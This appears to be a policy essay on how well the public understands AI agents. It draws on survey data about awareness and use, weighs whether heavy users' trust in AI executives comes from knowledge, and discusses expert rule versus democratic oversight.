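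Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out when people will believe a cue. In his model, a listener chooses between two options after hearing advice from a speaker who may lie. If she has no other reason to trust the speaker, she will follow the advice only if she thinks the speaker probably shares her interests and might know which option is better. If she is wrong about either, the advice may hurt her. A penalty for lying, or a good chance that someone will check the advice, can make up for a lack of shared interests. Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a laboratory, where people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly and took advice from someone who might profit from their mistakes. Burnett and colleagues note that the experiments supported the theory.

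By this standard, a company's assurance that its agent is safe should not persuade anyone by itself, because the company gains if people believe it. The assurance is more credible if a regulator can test it and fine the company for lying. Voters might then need only one fact, such as whether an independent inspector had passed Muse. In California, though, voters knew the insurance industry and could easily guess its interests. People who receive agents' messages may not have such a simple cue.

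### Rule by those who understand

The best argument for leaving the decisions to people who understand agents is that nobody else can keep up. A legislator who read about ChatGPT agent in 2025 might spend two years writing rules for a tool that stops at every login. Someone who watches agents fail every day is more likely to know which safeguard would have prevented the last failure. People already let specialists decide which medicines are safe. A public alarmed by one story about eggs could also demand a ban on agents that mostly work.

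In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Dahl (1985) used the term "guardianship" for rule by a wise and well-meaning elite. He traced the idea to Plato and Confucius, and refused to dismiss it merely because dictators had abused it. He tested it on nuclear weapons, where the case for experts looked strongest because few subjects were as complicated and none mattered more. He had also written in a 1953 essay, quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy.

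Even so, Dahl argued that technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. A nuclear strategist could estimate how many people a missile would kill, but could not work out from that whether a government may threaten to kill them to prevent a war, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think strategists were better than other people at answering such questions, and thought their work might even have dulled their moral sense.

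Most policies also involve risk, and experts have no special authority on which risks are worth taking. Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so comparing the averages does not settle which is better. Most people choose the certain rescue, but most choose the gamble when the same options are worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

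Agents raise similar choices. An engineer could measure how often Muse invites a buyer over while the owner is out, and how much time owners would lose if Muse always asked them first. But no measurement can settle how much of an owner's time is worth losing to spare a buyer a wasted trip, because the two losses fall on different people.

Dahl also doubted that expertise in one field carries over to others. He suggested asking anyone who claimed such broad expertise to propose policies in a dozen fields, then having specialists in each field examine the answers. Nuclear planners had made mistakes that outsiders foresaw. For example, when the United States decided to put several warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict trouble. The Soviet Union then put several warheads on its own missiles, and arms control became harder.

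Even wise guardians would need somebody to check them. Voters who delegate power to an expert agency can take it back, but guardians would keep theirs unless people removed them by revolution. Dahl thought power tends to corrupt, and he agreed with the philosopher John Stuart Mill that people are safe from others only as far as they can protect themselves. He concluded that a government should use experts and keep them under its control.

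AI companies already make some choices that govern other people when they set an agent's defaults, even though few people propose that heavy agent users should govern anyone. A user who dislikes the defaults can change the settings or stop using the agent, but someone who receives an email from the agent can do neither. Because a legislature could still overrule the company, this is delegation rather than guardianship. The delegation will work only if legislators find out what the defaults are.

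A defender of experts could reply that many decisions about agents are mostly technical. Stopping an agent from obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, for example, is a job for engineers. Dahl did not claim that the public was already good at difficult policy questions, and he looked for ways to make it better. According to Warren and Gastil, he was the first to suggest a randomly selected "mini-populace", in 1989. Researchers who evaluated Oregon's 2010 panels of this kind gave them high marks but found one weakness, in how well members had examined the values behind each measure, and experts cannot answer those questions for them.

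### What each answer needs to be true

A panel is useful only if its members' conclusions come from studying agents rather than from how the panel was run. Two panels briefed by different authors ought to reach similar views. People outside the panel must also hear of the result and believe it. Oregon's panels reached roughly a third of voters, who were about to vote on the measures the panels had studied. A panel on agents would probably reach fewer.

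Institutions need information that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. If recipients can usually recognise an agent, complaints may be enough. If they can't, officials may take a lack of complaints to mean that agents are safe, so regulators will need access to company records, or reporters will have to uncover problems some other way.

Rule by experts would harm the public least if heavy users differed from everyone else only in what they know. If the two groups want different things, putting heavy users in charge would give heavy users what they want. Somebody outside the group would also need the power to remove them.

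A country could combine the three. Engineers could work out how agents fail, a regulator could inspect the companies, and a panel could say which failures matter most. Most people would then not need to learn how agents work, but the process would take time. British Columbia's assembly spent ten months on a voting system that did not change during that period, while Dots went from a $100 plan to a $20 one in about two months.

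## How large the gap is and whether it is closing

In early 2026, nearly every adult in the United States had heard of AI, about half used a chatbot, and perhaps one in twenty had ever used an agent. These figures are rough because surveys rarely ask people directly whether they know what an agent is. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general or about chatbots, and the companies that sell agents publish figures only about their own customers. If most people knew what an agent was, a citizens' panel on AI agents would be easier to publicise and a regulator's complaints line would be more useful.

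### What comes to mind

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. Only 3% had heard nothing at all. Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in 2026, so the latest figure may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. The survey also found that 44% had heard a lot about chatbots and 49% used them.

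The published results include no matching question about agents. The closest is an open-ended question in which Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Less than 0.5% named agents, which is about 25 people at most in a sample of that size.

A question about first associations measures what comes to mind first, not everything people know. Agents got less than 0.5%, but so did driverless cars, which Americans have certainly heard of, so the low figure doesn't show that almost nobody has heard of agents. The coding also matters, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) includes people who simply named a brand in the chatbot category. A programmer who keeps six agents running all day and answered "Claude" would probably be counted as thinking of chatbots.

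The question is more useful for showing what people picture when a pollster or politician says "AI". In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Most of them were probably not thinking of software that answers a landlord's email, so the result is weak evidence of their views on agents in particular. Pew also finished the survey more than six months before Meta and OpenAI released always-on agents to consumers, so a repeat today might well produce different results.

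People can have heard of a technology without understanding it. In *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, a survey published by the British government, 97% of people had heard of AI, but only 17% said they could explain it in detail. Another 17% had heard of it but could not explain it at all. The share who could describe today's agents accurately is probably well below 17%, since people were rating themselves and a person can explain AI well without knowing whether an agent may spend its owner's money.

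### One in twelve Americans?

The best American figure for agent use comes from a poll that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Ipsos in early March 2026. People have often misstated the figure. For example, NBC News' *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S.* quoted Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as saying that "One in 12 Americans has used an autonomous AI agent".

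The real figure is about half that, between 4% and 5% of adults, or roughly one in 22. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults but put the question about agents only to the 1,032 who had used an AI service in the past week, about half of the sample. Of those, 9% said they had at some point used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously. NBC's text gave the figure as 8% of AI users, which is one in twelve AI users rather than one in twelve adults. The story also said that they had used an agent in the past week, whereas Ipsos had asked whether they had ever done so.

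The true share could be somewhat higher, because Ipsos did not ask people who had tried an agent in January but used no AI in the week before the survey. The figure could also be inaccurate because people don't always know what to call the tool they used, or don't tick every box that applies. Only 75% of the same AI users said they had ever typed a question or prompt. Some of the others may have only read an AI summary above their search results, which counted as using Google's Gemini, and the rest probably failed to tick the box.

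Most people who use AI use it lightly. In the March poll, 62% of AI users said that on their busiest day of the week they had given it one or two quick tasks, and 6% said they had relied on it heavily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. These figures don't separate agents from chatbots, so they set only a loose upper limit on how many people could be heavy agent users.

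Two later waves of the Epoch AI poll do little to update the March result. In July the researchers interviewed 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This does not necessarily mean they used agents, since a worker who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot instead of asking a colleague could truthfully say the same. The result is also not comparable with March because Ipsos excluded people without jobs.

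The October wave again surveyed the whole adult population, with 2,015 respondents, and began a monthly series that will repeat the same core questions. Epoch AI's documentation for the wave, in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), does not mention agents. Epoch AI warns there that changes in wording since March may have affected how people report their use of AI.

### A small group does most of the delegating

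Surveys of two thousand people include too few heavy agent users to study, but company records include many. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records up to June 11, 2026 to compare Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work, with ChatGPT. It gives a much fuller account of the research OpenAI summarised in *How agents are transforming work*.

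They divided users into three groups: individual users, who had personal accounts, including free ones; organisational users, who had accounts through an employer or another organisation; and OpenAI's own workers. For each group, they calculated how many of the people who had used either product in the previous 28 days had used Codex at least once, and how much of the group's output, measured in tokens, came from Codex.

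| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because a few people delegate far more than the rest. Among individual users, less than 1% of people used Codex to produce 16.5% of all output. On average, each of them got more than 16 times as much output from Codex alone as the average user got from both products together. Engineers at OpenAI's business customers show the same pattern. The average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens, because many engineers did not use it and those who did used it heavily.

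Even among Codex users, usage varies widely. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had agents working for two and a half hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two tasks at once in the week Johnston and colleagues examined.

These records don't show how many people in any country use agents. They cover one company's products, so someone who works only with Anthropic's Claude Code is either missing or counted as a ChatGPT user who doesn't use agents. People who used neither ChatGPT nor Codex that month are also missing, and including them would make the share of Codex users even smaller. The two products also don't divide neatly into agent and chatbot, since ChatGPT used an outside tool in 21.9% of its turns and Codex used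 none in about 40%. All the researchers worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, and the company has an interest in showing that agents are catching on. But the concentration is so extreme that none of these problems seems likely to account for it.

### Britain, Germany and Australia

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) ran a much larger survey than either American pollster. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses and got 30,698 usable responses. It found that 97% of adults were aware of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. Use varied with education, from 75% of people with a degree to 19% of people with no qualifications. The knowledge-gap hypothesis would predict this kind of difference, though a single survey can't show whether it is growing.

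DSIT also found that 19% of adults had recently used AI at work that could make decisions and "take action" without being told each step. That is about four times the American figure for agents. It seems unlikely that the British were so far ahead, and the wording probably explains most of the difference. Ipsos gave "autonomous AI agent" as its example, and people who don't know the term may have passed over it. DSIT described the behaviour in ordinary words, so its figure may include people who use agents without calling them that, as well as people whose office software sorts a queue of requests by itself. Without follow-up questions, it is impossible to tell how many of the 19% had used an agent.

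In Germany, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,003 people by the country's digital industry association, found that 15% used AI daily and 40% did not use it at all. More than half of the non-users could not imagine ever using it. The survey covered AI in general.

An earlier German poll did ask about agents, but its results are a poor measure of how many people use them. YouGov surveyed 1,020 consumers online in July 2025 for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, and Fulde announced on the company's website that 39% were using AI agents or considering it. That figure combines people who use agents with people who were only considering them. The most common use was translation, at 56%. Most translation requests need only a reply from a chatbot, so many of the reported agents were probably not agents.

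In an October 2026 survey of 1,442 adults, Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, asked Australians whether they would want an agent. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% would consider using a personal agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday jobs, even adding items to a shopping list, without checking with them first. Among Americans who answered the same questions, 32% would consider using an agent.

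Only 12% of Australians over 55 would consider using an AI agent, compared with 38% of those under 30. These figures measure willingness rather than awareness, and a person may refuse an agent because they know exactly what it does. But they suggest that the gap in use could last a long time even if agents become free. People who refuse will still get messages from other people's agents, but they won't have learned how agents produce them by using one themselves.

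### Which surveys to believe

The American polls by Pew and by Epoch AI with Ipsos deserve more weight than most because the pollsters recruit their panels at random. Ipsos, for instance, draws addresses at random and invites the people who live there, according to the account of the March wave in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). The panels can therefore include people who would never look for a survey. For years Pew also supplied tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home.

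In an opt-in poll, people volunteer, often through websites that reward them for answering. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting can't fix everything, because 70-year-olds who fill in online surveys for money also represent those who don't own a computer, and the two groups are unlikely to have the same experience of AI.

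Careless answers also distort an estimate more when what it measures is rare. Suppose four people in a hundred have used an agent, and one of the others ticks the box without reading it. The estimate rises from 4% to 5%, which is a quarter too high. The same mistake would hardly matter if the question were whether people have heard of AI, since nearly everyone has. Epoch AI's October poll included a fictitious AI service to catch careless answers, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it.

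Epoch AI's own polls show how much the choice of method could matter. Its first, an online survey run with Blue Rose Research in late 2025, found that about 60% of respondents (3,382 of 5,660) had used AI in the past week, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025). Three months later, the Ipsos panel put the share at half. In May 2026, *AI Usage in America* (2026), from the research firm SSRS, reported 65%. AI use almost certainly did not fall over the winter and rebound in spring, as the three figures together would suggest. The polls differed in several ways besides recruitment. For example, Blue Rose weighted its results to represent registered voters, and the 60% figure is unweighted.

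Random recruitment has its own weakness because most people don't reply. DSIT estimates that only 21% of the adults at its chosen addresses took part. If people who are less interested in technology are also less likely to take part, even a good survey will overstate how many people use AI.

### Signs that the gap is widening

Some of the clearest evidence comes from companies rather than individuals. Every month OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with the middle tenth. The top firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the typical ones in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by June, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The difference was largest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

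The ratio between top and typical firms can rise even when both use AI more. If a typical firm went from 100 tokens per user to 200, and a top firm from 260 to 1,660, the ratio would rise from 2.6 to 8.3. Typical firms did increase their use over the past year, roughly two- to threefold. OpenAI also redoes the ranking every month, so the leaders in June may not be the firms that led in January. The figures therefore show that the spread between customers has widened, but not that any particular group of firms has increased its lead.

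Tokens are also a poor measure of what people know. A firm could climb the ranking because three programmers started leaving their agents on overnight, even if the rest of the staff learned nothing about agents. OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, and it sells more of them when customers worry about falling behind. It does offer some evidence that people at the top firms work differently. In a given week, 19% of active users at those firms use skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, compared with 3% at typical firms.

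The tasks people give agents have also changed quickly. Using rough time estimates, Johnston and colleagues found that only 2.1% of individual Codex users in December 2025 had sent at least one request for work that would take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%, so an idea of agents formed in December would have been well out of date.

Evidence from consumers is thinner. PYMNTS (2026), a news and research site about payments, found that its "power users" of AI used it for 27 kinds of activity in December 2025, up from 25 three months earlier, while the number for other users did not change. This is a small increase, and most of the activities presumably involved chatbots.

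### Signs that it is closing

Other figures in the same OpenAI report point the other way. Since February, the number of people using Codex each week at its business customers had grown 108-fold in legal jobs, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and only fivefold in engineering. OpenAI does not give the starting numbers, so it is unclear how many people this growth represents. If one lawyer in a thousand used Codex in February, about one in nine does now, but if it was one in a hundred thousand, only about one in a thousand does. The paper by Johnston and colleagues suggests that the numbers were still small in June, when the average legal user at a customer's firm got 1.9% of their tokens from Codex.

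OpenAI's staff show how fast latecomers can catch up. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex, while its engineers already did more than half of their AI work with it. The share for legal and recruiting staff rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. But OpenAI trained its staff, set no limit on their usage, and had every reason to want them to use its own product. A county council or a school would probably move more slowly.

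Consumer agents may matter more for the public at large. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is about 3% of the two countries' adults, if each account belongs to a different adult. Only 4% to 5% of American adults had ever used an agent in March, so Muse alone could have raised that share by more than half. This assumes that most of the new account holders had not tried an agent before and that they used this one, but people can easily set up a free account and forget about it.

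OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan in December, but this probably did less to spread agents, because a cheaper plan helps people who already pay for AI and most people do not. In the March poll, 4% of American adults said they paid for a ChatGPT subscription and another 3% had one through an employer or school.

The gap is probably growing at the top, where heavy users are delegating larger jobs to more agents, mostly in the technical work where Karpathy saw the fastest progress. It is probably shrinking at the bottom, where millions of people are trying an agent for the first time. For democratic oversight, the change at the bottom matters more in one respect. The man who came to buy Robb's keyboard would have been helped more by a friend with a Muse account, who could tell him that sellers sometimes let software answer for them, than by knowing how OpenAI's engineers fill 71 hours of agent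 time in a day. The change at the top makes work harder for the regulators and reporters who have to understand agents on everyone else's behalf, because their knowledge becomes outdated faster.

More users also means more people receiving messages from agents. If each of the 10 million Muse accounts messaged only five strangers, 50 million messages would go to people who may never have heard of Muse. The number of people who need to recognise an agent could therefore grow faster than the number who are able to.

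### A question worth repeating

None of these sources can show whether the awareness gap is closing, because no pollster has published answers to the same question about agents from the same kind of sample over time. Epoch AI's new monthly series would be a good place to ask such a question, but Epoch would have to ask all adults, including those who used no AI that week.

Survey questions should describe what an agent does without using the word "agent". A pollster could ask respondents whether, in the past month, software has sent a message, booked something or bought something for them without their carrying out each step. Another question could test knowledge, for instance by asking whether any AI product now on sale can send an email that its owner has not read. The right answer is currently yes. The answers to other knowledge questions will change as the products do, so the pollster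 would need to keep the questions fixed and update the answer key.

Waiting for more survey results would also help. In March and April 2026, Epoch AI asked three times whether people had used Claude in the past week, and 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% said they had. The samples were only just large enough for this to count as a rise. Surveys with a similar question about agents would detect a doubling almost at once, but might need a year to confirm a change of one percentage point.

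Gaps between groups are even harder to track. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, puts the gap between men and women in personal use of AI at 12 percentage points in April 2025 and 9 in November. Each survey included only about 1,100 people, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Comparing people who use agents with people who don't would be the most informative way to track the gap. The gap that matters for oversight would be closing if non-users' scores on the knowledge questions rose steadily toward users' scores, regardless of how many tokens the heaviest users consumed. Wider use of agents would not close it if the remaining non-users still described agents as the supervised tools they were in 2025.

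## Do heavy users want different rules because they know more?

Americans who use AI heavily are more likely than the public as a whole to trust an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on regulating AI. In late May 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whose judgment they would trust more. The public as a whole chose their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% not sure, while heavy users chose the chief executive by 44% to 34% (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026).

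The reason matters, because heavy users' opinions deserve extra weight only if they come from knowledge rather than from politics or income.

The poll is only a rough guide. Morning Consult surveyed people online, and it usually draws on opt-in panels. The Washington AI Network, a forum for companies, officials and journalists, published the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The network describes the heavy users sometimes as "daily AI users" and sometimes as people who use AI "several times a day". The poll also asked about AI in general rather than agents specifically. If one American in 22 had ever used an agent, as the Ipsos figures from March suggest, only about 70 respondents had, and far fewer were heavy agent users.

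### Taking the heavy users out

The whole public includes the heavy users, so comparing the two hides part of the difference. The network puts heavy users at 18% of adults. They therefore account for 7.9 of the 26 percentage points that went to the chief executive (18% of 44). The other 18.1 points came from the remaining 82% of adults, which means that about 22% of those people chose the chief executive. The same sum for the other answers gives this:

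| | Member of Congress | AI company chief executive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| Everyone else | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| All adults | 34% | 26% | 40% |

The two groups trust Congress equally, but heavy users are half as likely to be unsure and twice as likely to pick the chief executive. The comparison barely depends on how heavy use is defined. Pew Research Center found in February that 16% of adults used chatbots at least several times a day and about a quarter used them daily. If the 44% of heavy users who chose the chief executive represents everyone who uses AI daily, the share of other people choosing the chief executive falls only from 22% to about 20%.

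The sample included only roughly 270 heavy users, so their ten-point preference for chief executives over Congress could be due to chance. The gap between 44% and 22% is much too large to be due to chance, though a skewed sample could still have produced it. The poll also doesn't show that unsure people turn to chief executives as they use AI more, because Morning Consult interviewed each person only once.

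### Do they want different rules at all?

People can trust a chief executive's judgment without wanting fewer rules. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel about regulation. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Only 6% of heavy users said it had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users. Heavy users and non-users differed most on whether the government had done about the right amount, which 29% of heavy users and 15% of non-users said it had.

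Annenberg defines heavy users more loosely, as anyone who had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, about a third of adults. But Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* also found that both users and non-users preferred more regulation.

Heavy users' views on data centres differed sharply between the Morning Consult and Annenberg polls. Two thirds of Morning Consult's heavy users supported having one nearby, while Annenberg's opposed it by 60% to 17%. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which about a quarter of its heavy users chose. Its looser definition of heavy use can't explain much of the remaining gap, because even if all the supporters were in the half who used AI almost every day, only 36% of that half would be in favour.

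I would trust Annenberg more because it used a random panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an extreme example of how wrong an opt-in poll can be. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew's panel put the figure at 3%.

The difference between heavy users and other people may be smaller than it appears in the Morning Consult poll. Heavy users are nearly as likely as other people to want regulation, but more of them seem willing to let a company's chief executive judge what that regulation should be.

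### Four possible reasons

Heavy users would probably say they want different rules because they know more. They have seen what AI gets right and how it fails, and may have concluded that the people who build it understand it better than legislators do.

Self-selection would put the attitude before the use. People who already like technology and business may take up AI sooner and use it more.

Heavy users could also have reason to oppose rules that would take up their time or cost them money. If a rule had required Muse to check with Robb before every reply, he would have spent more time selling a keyboard.

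Familiarity might create trust without teaching users much. Someone whose agent has handled 200 emails without trouble may stop worrying about the next one and start to think well of the company that makes it, while knowing no more about how the agent works.

All four could be partly true, but they predict different results if researchers inform people about AI or give it to them to use.

| Explanation | People read a balanced briefing | People picked at random use AI for months |
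|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | They move towards heavy users' views | They move towards heavy users' views as they learn |
| Self-selection | They divide according to the values they already had | They change little |
| Material interest | They change little | They oppose rules that cost them time or money |
| Familiarity | They change little | They trust AI companies more, whether or not they learn much |

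### What heavy users know

Heavy users probably do know more about what the latest tools can do, but this doesn't seem to extend to AI in general. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 and asked them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users judged only 49% of the statements correctly, compared with 48% for the whole sample, and both scores are about what random guessing would produce.

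This was an opt-in sample too, and a person can be good at using AI without knowing many facts about it. Still, false confidence may help explain why so few heavy users in the Morning Consult poll were unsure. Similarly, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 28% of heavy users were unsure, compared with 42% of non-users, although neither option involved companies.

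*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) measured people's knowledge directly. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and asked three factual questions, including one that tested whether they could pick out Anthropic as an AI company. About 23% got all three right.

The survey included a conjoint experiment, a method for inferring what people care about from their choices between packages. Each person saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.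 Because the features varied at random, researchers could measure each one's appeal by how often proposals containing it were chosen.

People who answered all three factual questions correctly preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than others did, and were more likely to say that AI needed regulation. If knowledge made people trust chief executives, we would expect the opposite results. But the test was easy, and it didn't cover agents or the practical knowledge that comes from heavy use. Lundgren and Tallberg also call this comparison exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance.

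People who know about AI rules do not necessarily want them. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 German survey of 1,506 people. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned rules, but support for legal requirements depended more on people's politics and on whether they thought those rules were strict enough.

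### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

In 2006 few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Among people who had heard some or a lot about it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Some researchers expected the rest of the public to view it more favorably as they learned more, an optimistic version of the deficit model.

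*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested that expectation on about 1,850 people. Roughly 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score was more favourable.

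The information divided people by their values but barely changed the overall average, which was 2.66 without the extra paragraphs and 2.65 with them. Individualists, who tend to dislike restraints on markets, averaged 2.62 without the information and 2.73 with it. Communitarians, who are more suspicious of business, averaged 2.70 without it and 2.54 with it. The differences are small but run in opposite directions, as self-selection would predict.

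Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, private gun ownership and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can hardly have made them less worried about mad cow disease. It is more likely that a general outlook made some people both less worried and more inclined to read about new technology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that pollsters who credited familiarity with reducing worry "have been confusing cause with effect".

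Heavy AI users might trust chief executives for the same sort of reason. But reading two paragraphs is very different from using a tool every day, and the experiment covered risks and benefits rather than rules. More information doesn't always divide people, either. The views of AI users and non-users moved closer together in a forum that Meta ran with Stanford, where participants had much more information than two paragraphs.

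### What using AI does to people

There appears to be no published randomised study in which people used AI agents, or saw them demonstrated, and were then asked how the law should treat agents. Two experiments with chatbots are closely related but don't answer the question.

In the *DeliberationBench* (2026) experiment, people discussed policy proposals with a chatbot, and half of the twelve topics concerned AI chatbots themselves. The control group talked to a chatbot about travel, because the researchers thought that merely talking to one might change people's views on AI. This was sensible for a study of discussion, but it left no group of non-users for comparison.

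*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support from AI shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. So regular use can probably change how people feel about AI, an effect that self-selection alone would not explain. But the trial was about whom people like to confide in, and a person could enjoy talking to ChatGPT and still want strict rules for OpenAI.

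Researchers disagree about whether trust weakens support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links high trust in AI with less support for government intervention. Lundgren and Tallberg, with a much larger sample, found no significant link between trusting technology firms and opposing regulation in general. People who trusted the firms still slightly preferred government rules to company rules, though less strongly than others did.

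The evidence on material interest is limited and mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The better-off group cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation, which makes sense if they expect to gain from AI. But they also preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than the other group did, the opposite of what Morning Consult found among heavy users. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm employment (57% and 58%). None of these surveys included a question about a rule that would disadvantage heavy users, where self-interest should be easiest to see.

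I think self-selection and familiarity are more likely than knowledge to explain why heavy users trust chief executives. The case against knowledge as the explanation is stronger than the case for either self-selection or familiarity, because nobody has measured the same people's trust before and after they became heavy users.

### What people want without knowing much

People can have firm priorities for AI without detailed knowledge of it. In the conjoint experiment, proposals that aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, and those that aimed at innovation won 44%. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. People in all seven countries preferred safety, though less strongly in India and China, and the preference was about as strong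 among people who knew more about AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the same preference among American voters surveyed by Fox News in May.

Preferences about who should write the rules were much weaker. People favored proposals from governments over those from technology firms by only about three percentage points. This preference was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of choices than in the first, which suggests that people had almost no preference at first. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms.

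Politics seems to affect whom people trust as well. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points, to 74%. The White House changed parties between the two surveys. If confidence depends this much on who is in office, people asked to choose between Congress and chief executives in a poll may answer differently after the next election.

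General attitudes to AI are more consistent across surveys, at least in direction. Roser compared five American surveys with random samples, and each found more people negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Pew offered a middle answer, 52% said they were more concerned than excited and 9% said the reverse. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. A politician could use these surveys to show that Americans are wary of AI, but not to measure exactly how wary.

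Annenberg's survey is a good test of whether opinions are stable because it questioned mostly the same people twice, four months apart. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in spring and 68% in summer, a difference that could be chance. Opinion changed more on a specific issue, with opposition to new local data centres rising from 49% to 61% over the same period.

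Some preferences probably wouldn't change even if people learned more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 81% would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even when asked to assume the AI had proved more accurate. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

Such priorities can guide the rules for agents but leave many details open. Two people who both put safety first could still disagree about whether an agent should have to ask its owner before answering a stranger.

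### Giving people agents to use

Researchers could start by studying people who did not choose to use AI. Nearly a third of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires it. If these workers trust chief executives as much as people who use AI equally often by choice do, self-selection is probably not the main reason for the gap.

A randomised trial would be a better test. Researchers could recruit about 1,650 people who have never used an agent and randomly assign them to three groups of about 550. One group would get an agent free for three months, another would get a balanced briefing with demonstrations, and the third would get neither. A trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points, the same as the gap between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users.

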